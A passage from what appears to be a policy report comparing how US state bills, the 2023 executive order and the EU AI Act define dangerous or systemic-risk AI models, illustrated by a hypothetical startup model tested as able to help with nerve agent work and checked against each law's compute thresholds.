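| Section 3(k), 2023 | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Change in difficulty for people without expertise |
| SB 1047, early version | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause without access" | Difficulty with and without the model |
| SB 1047, final version | "Caused or materially enabled" | Contribution to mass casualties |
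| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | "Expert-level assistance" | Quality of the help |
| Latta amendment | "Substantially facilitate" | Amount of help, to anyone |
| FRONTIER Act | "Assistance that is not publicly available" | Availability of the help elsewhere |
| EU Code of Practice | Significantly lower barriers for malicious actors | Change in difficulty for attackers of any skill |

As in the state laws, the EU's weapons language specifies which risks developers should assess, while Article 51 of the Act sets the criteria for which models are covered.

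### One model under three definitions

Suppose a startup with $20 million in annual revenue trains a general language model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text. The training takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. Tests show the model can guide a beginner through most of the work of making a nerve agent.

This is a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k) because it is large and general enough and clearly matches the weapons clause. Even if the order were still in force, the startup would not have to report the model under the interim test, whose threshold was 10^26 operations.

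SB 53 does not cover the model either, because the startup trained it with only about a tenth of the computing power the law requires. California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 might have covered the startup if better training methods had made its model as good as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

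The EU Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk if the startup offered it in Europe. The startup would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Neither low revenue nor publishing the weights would exempt the startup.

| Test | Is the startup's model covered? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3(k) of the order | Yes | Skill at weapons tasks |
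| The order's interim reporting test | No | Fewer than 10^26 operations |
| SB 53 | No | Fewer than 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Presumably yes | More than 10^25 operations |

The EU presumption is based on the computation used in training, not on the nerve agent tests, and the startup could try to rebut it by showing that its model is well behind the leading models in general ability. It is unclear whether matching them at one dangerous task would be enough to keep the model in the category. If training had used slightly less computation, say 9 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply, and the model would be in the category only if the Commission designated it.

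If the startup used more computing power to train its model, say 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53, though not a large one. It would have to publish the model's release date and intended uses but not the nerve agent tests, so the law would have little effect on the weapons problem.
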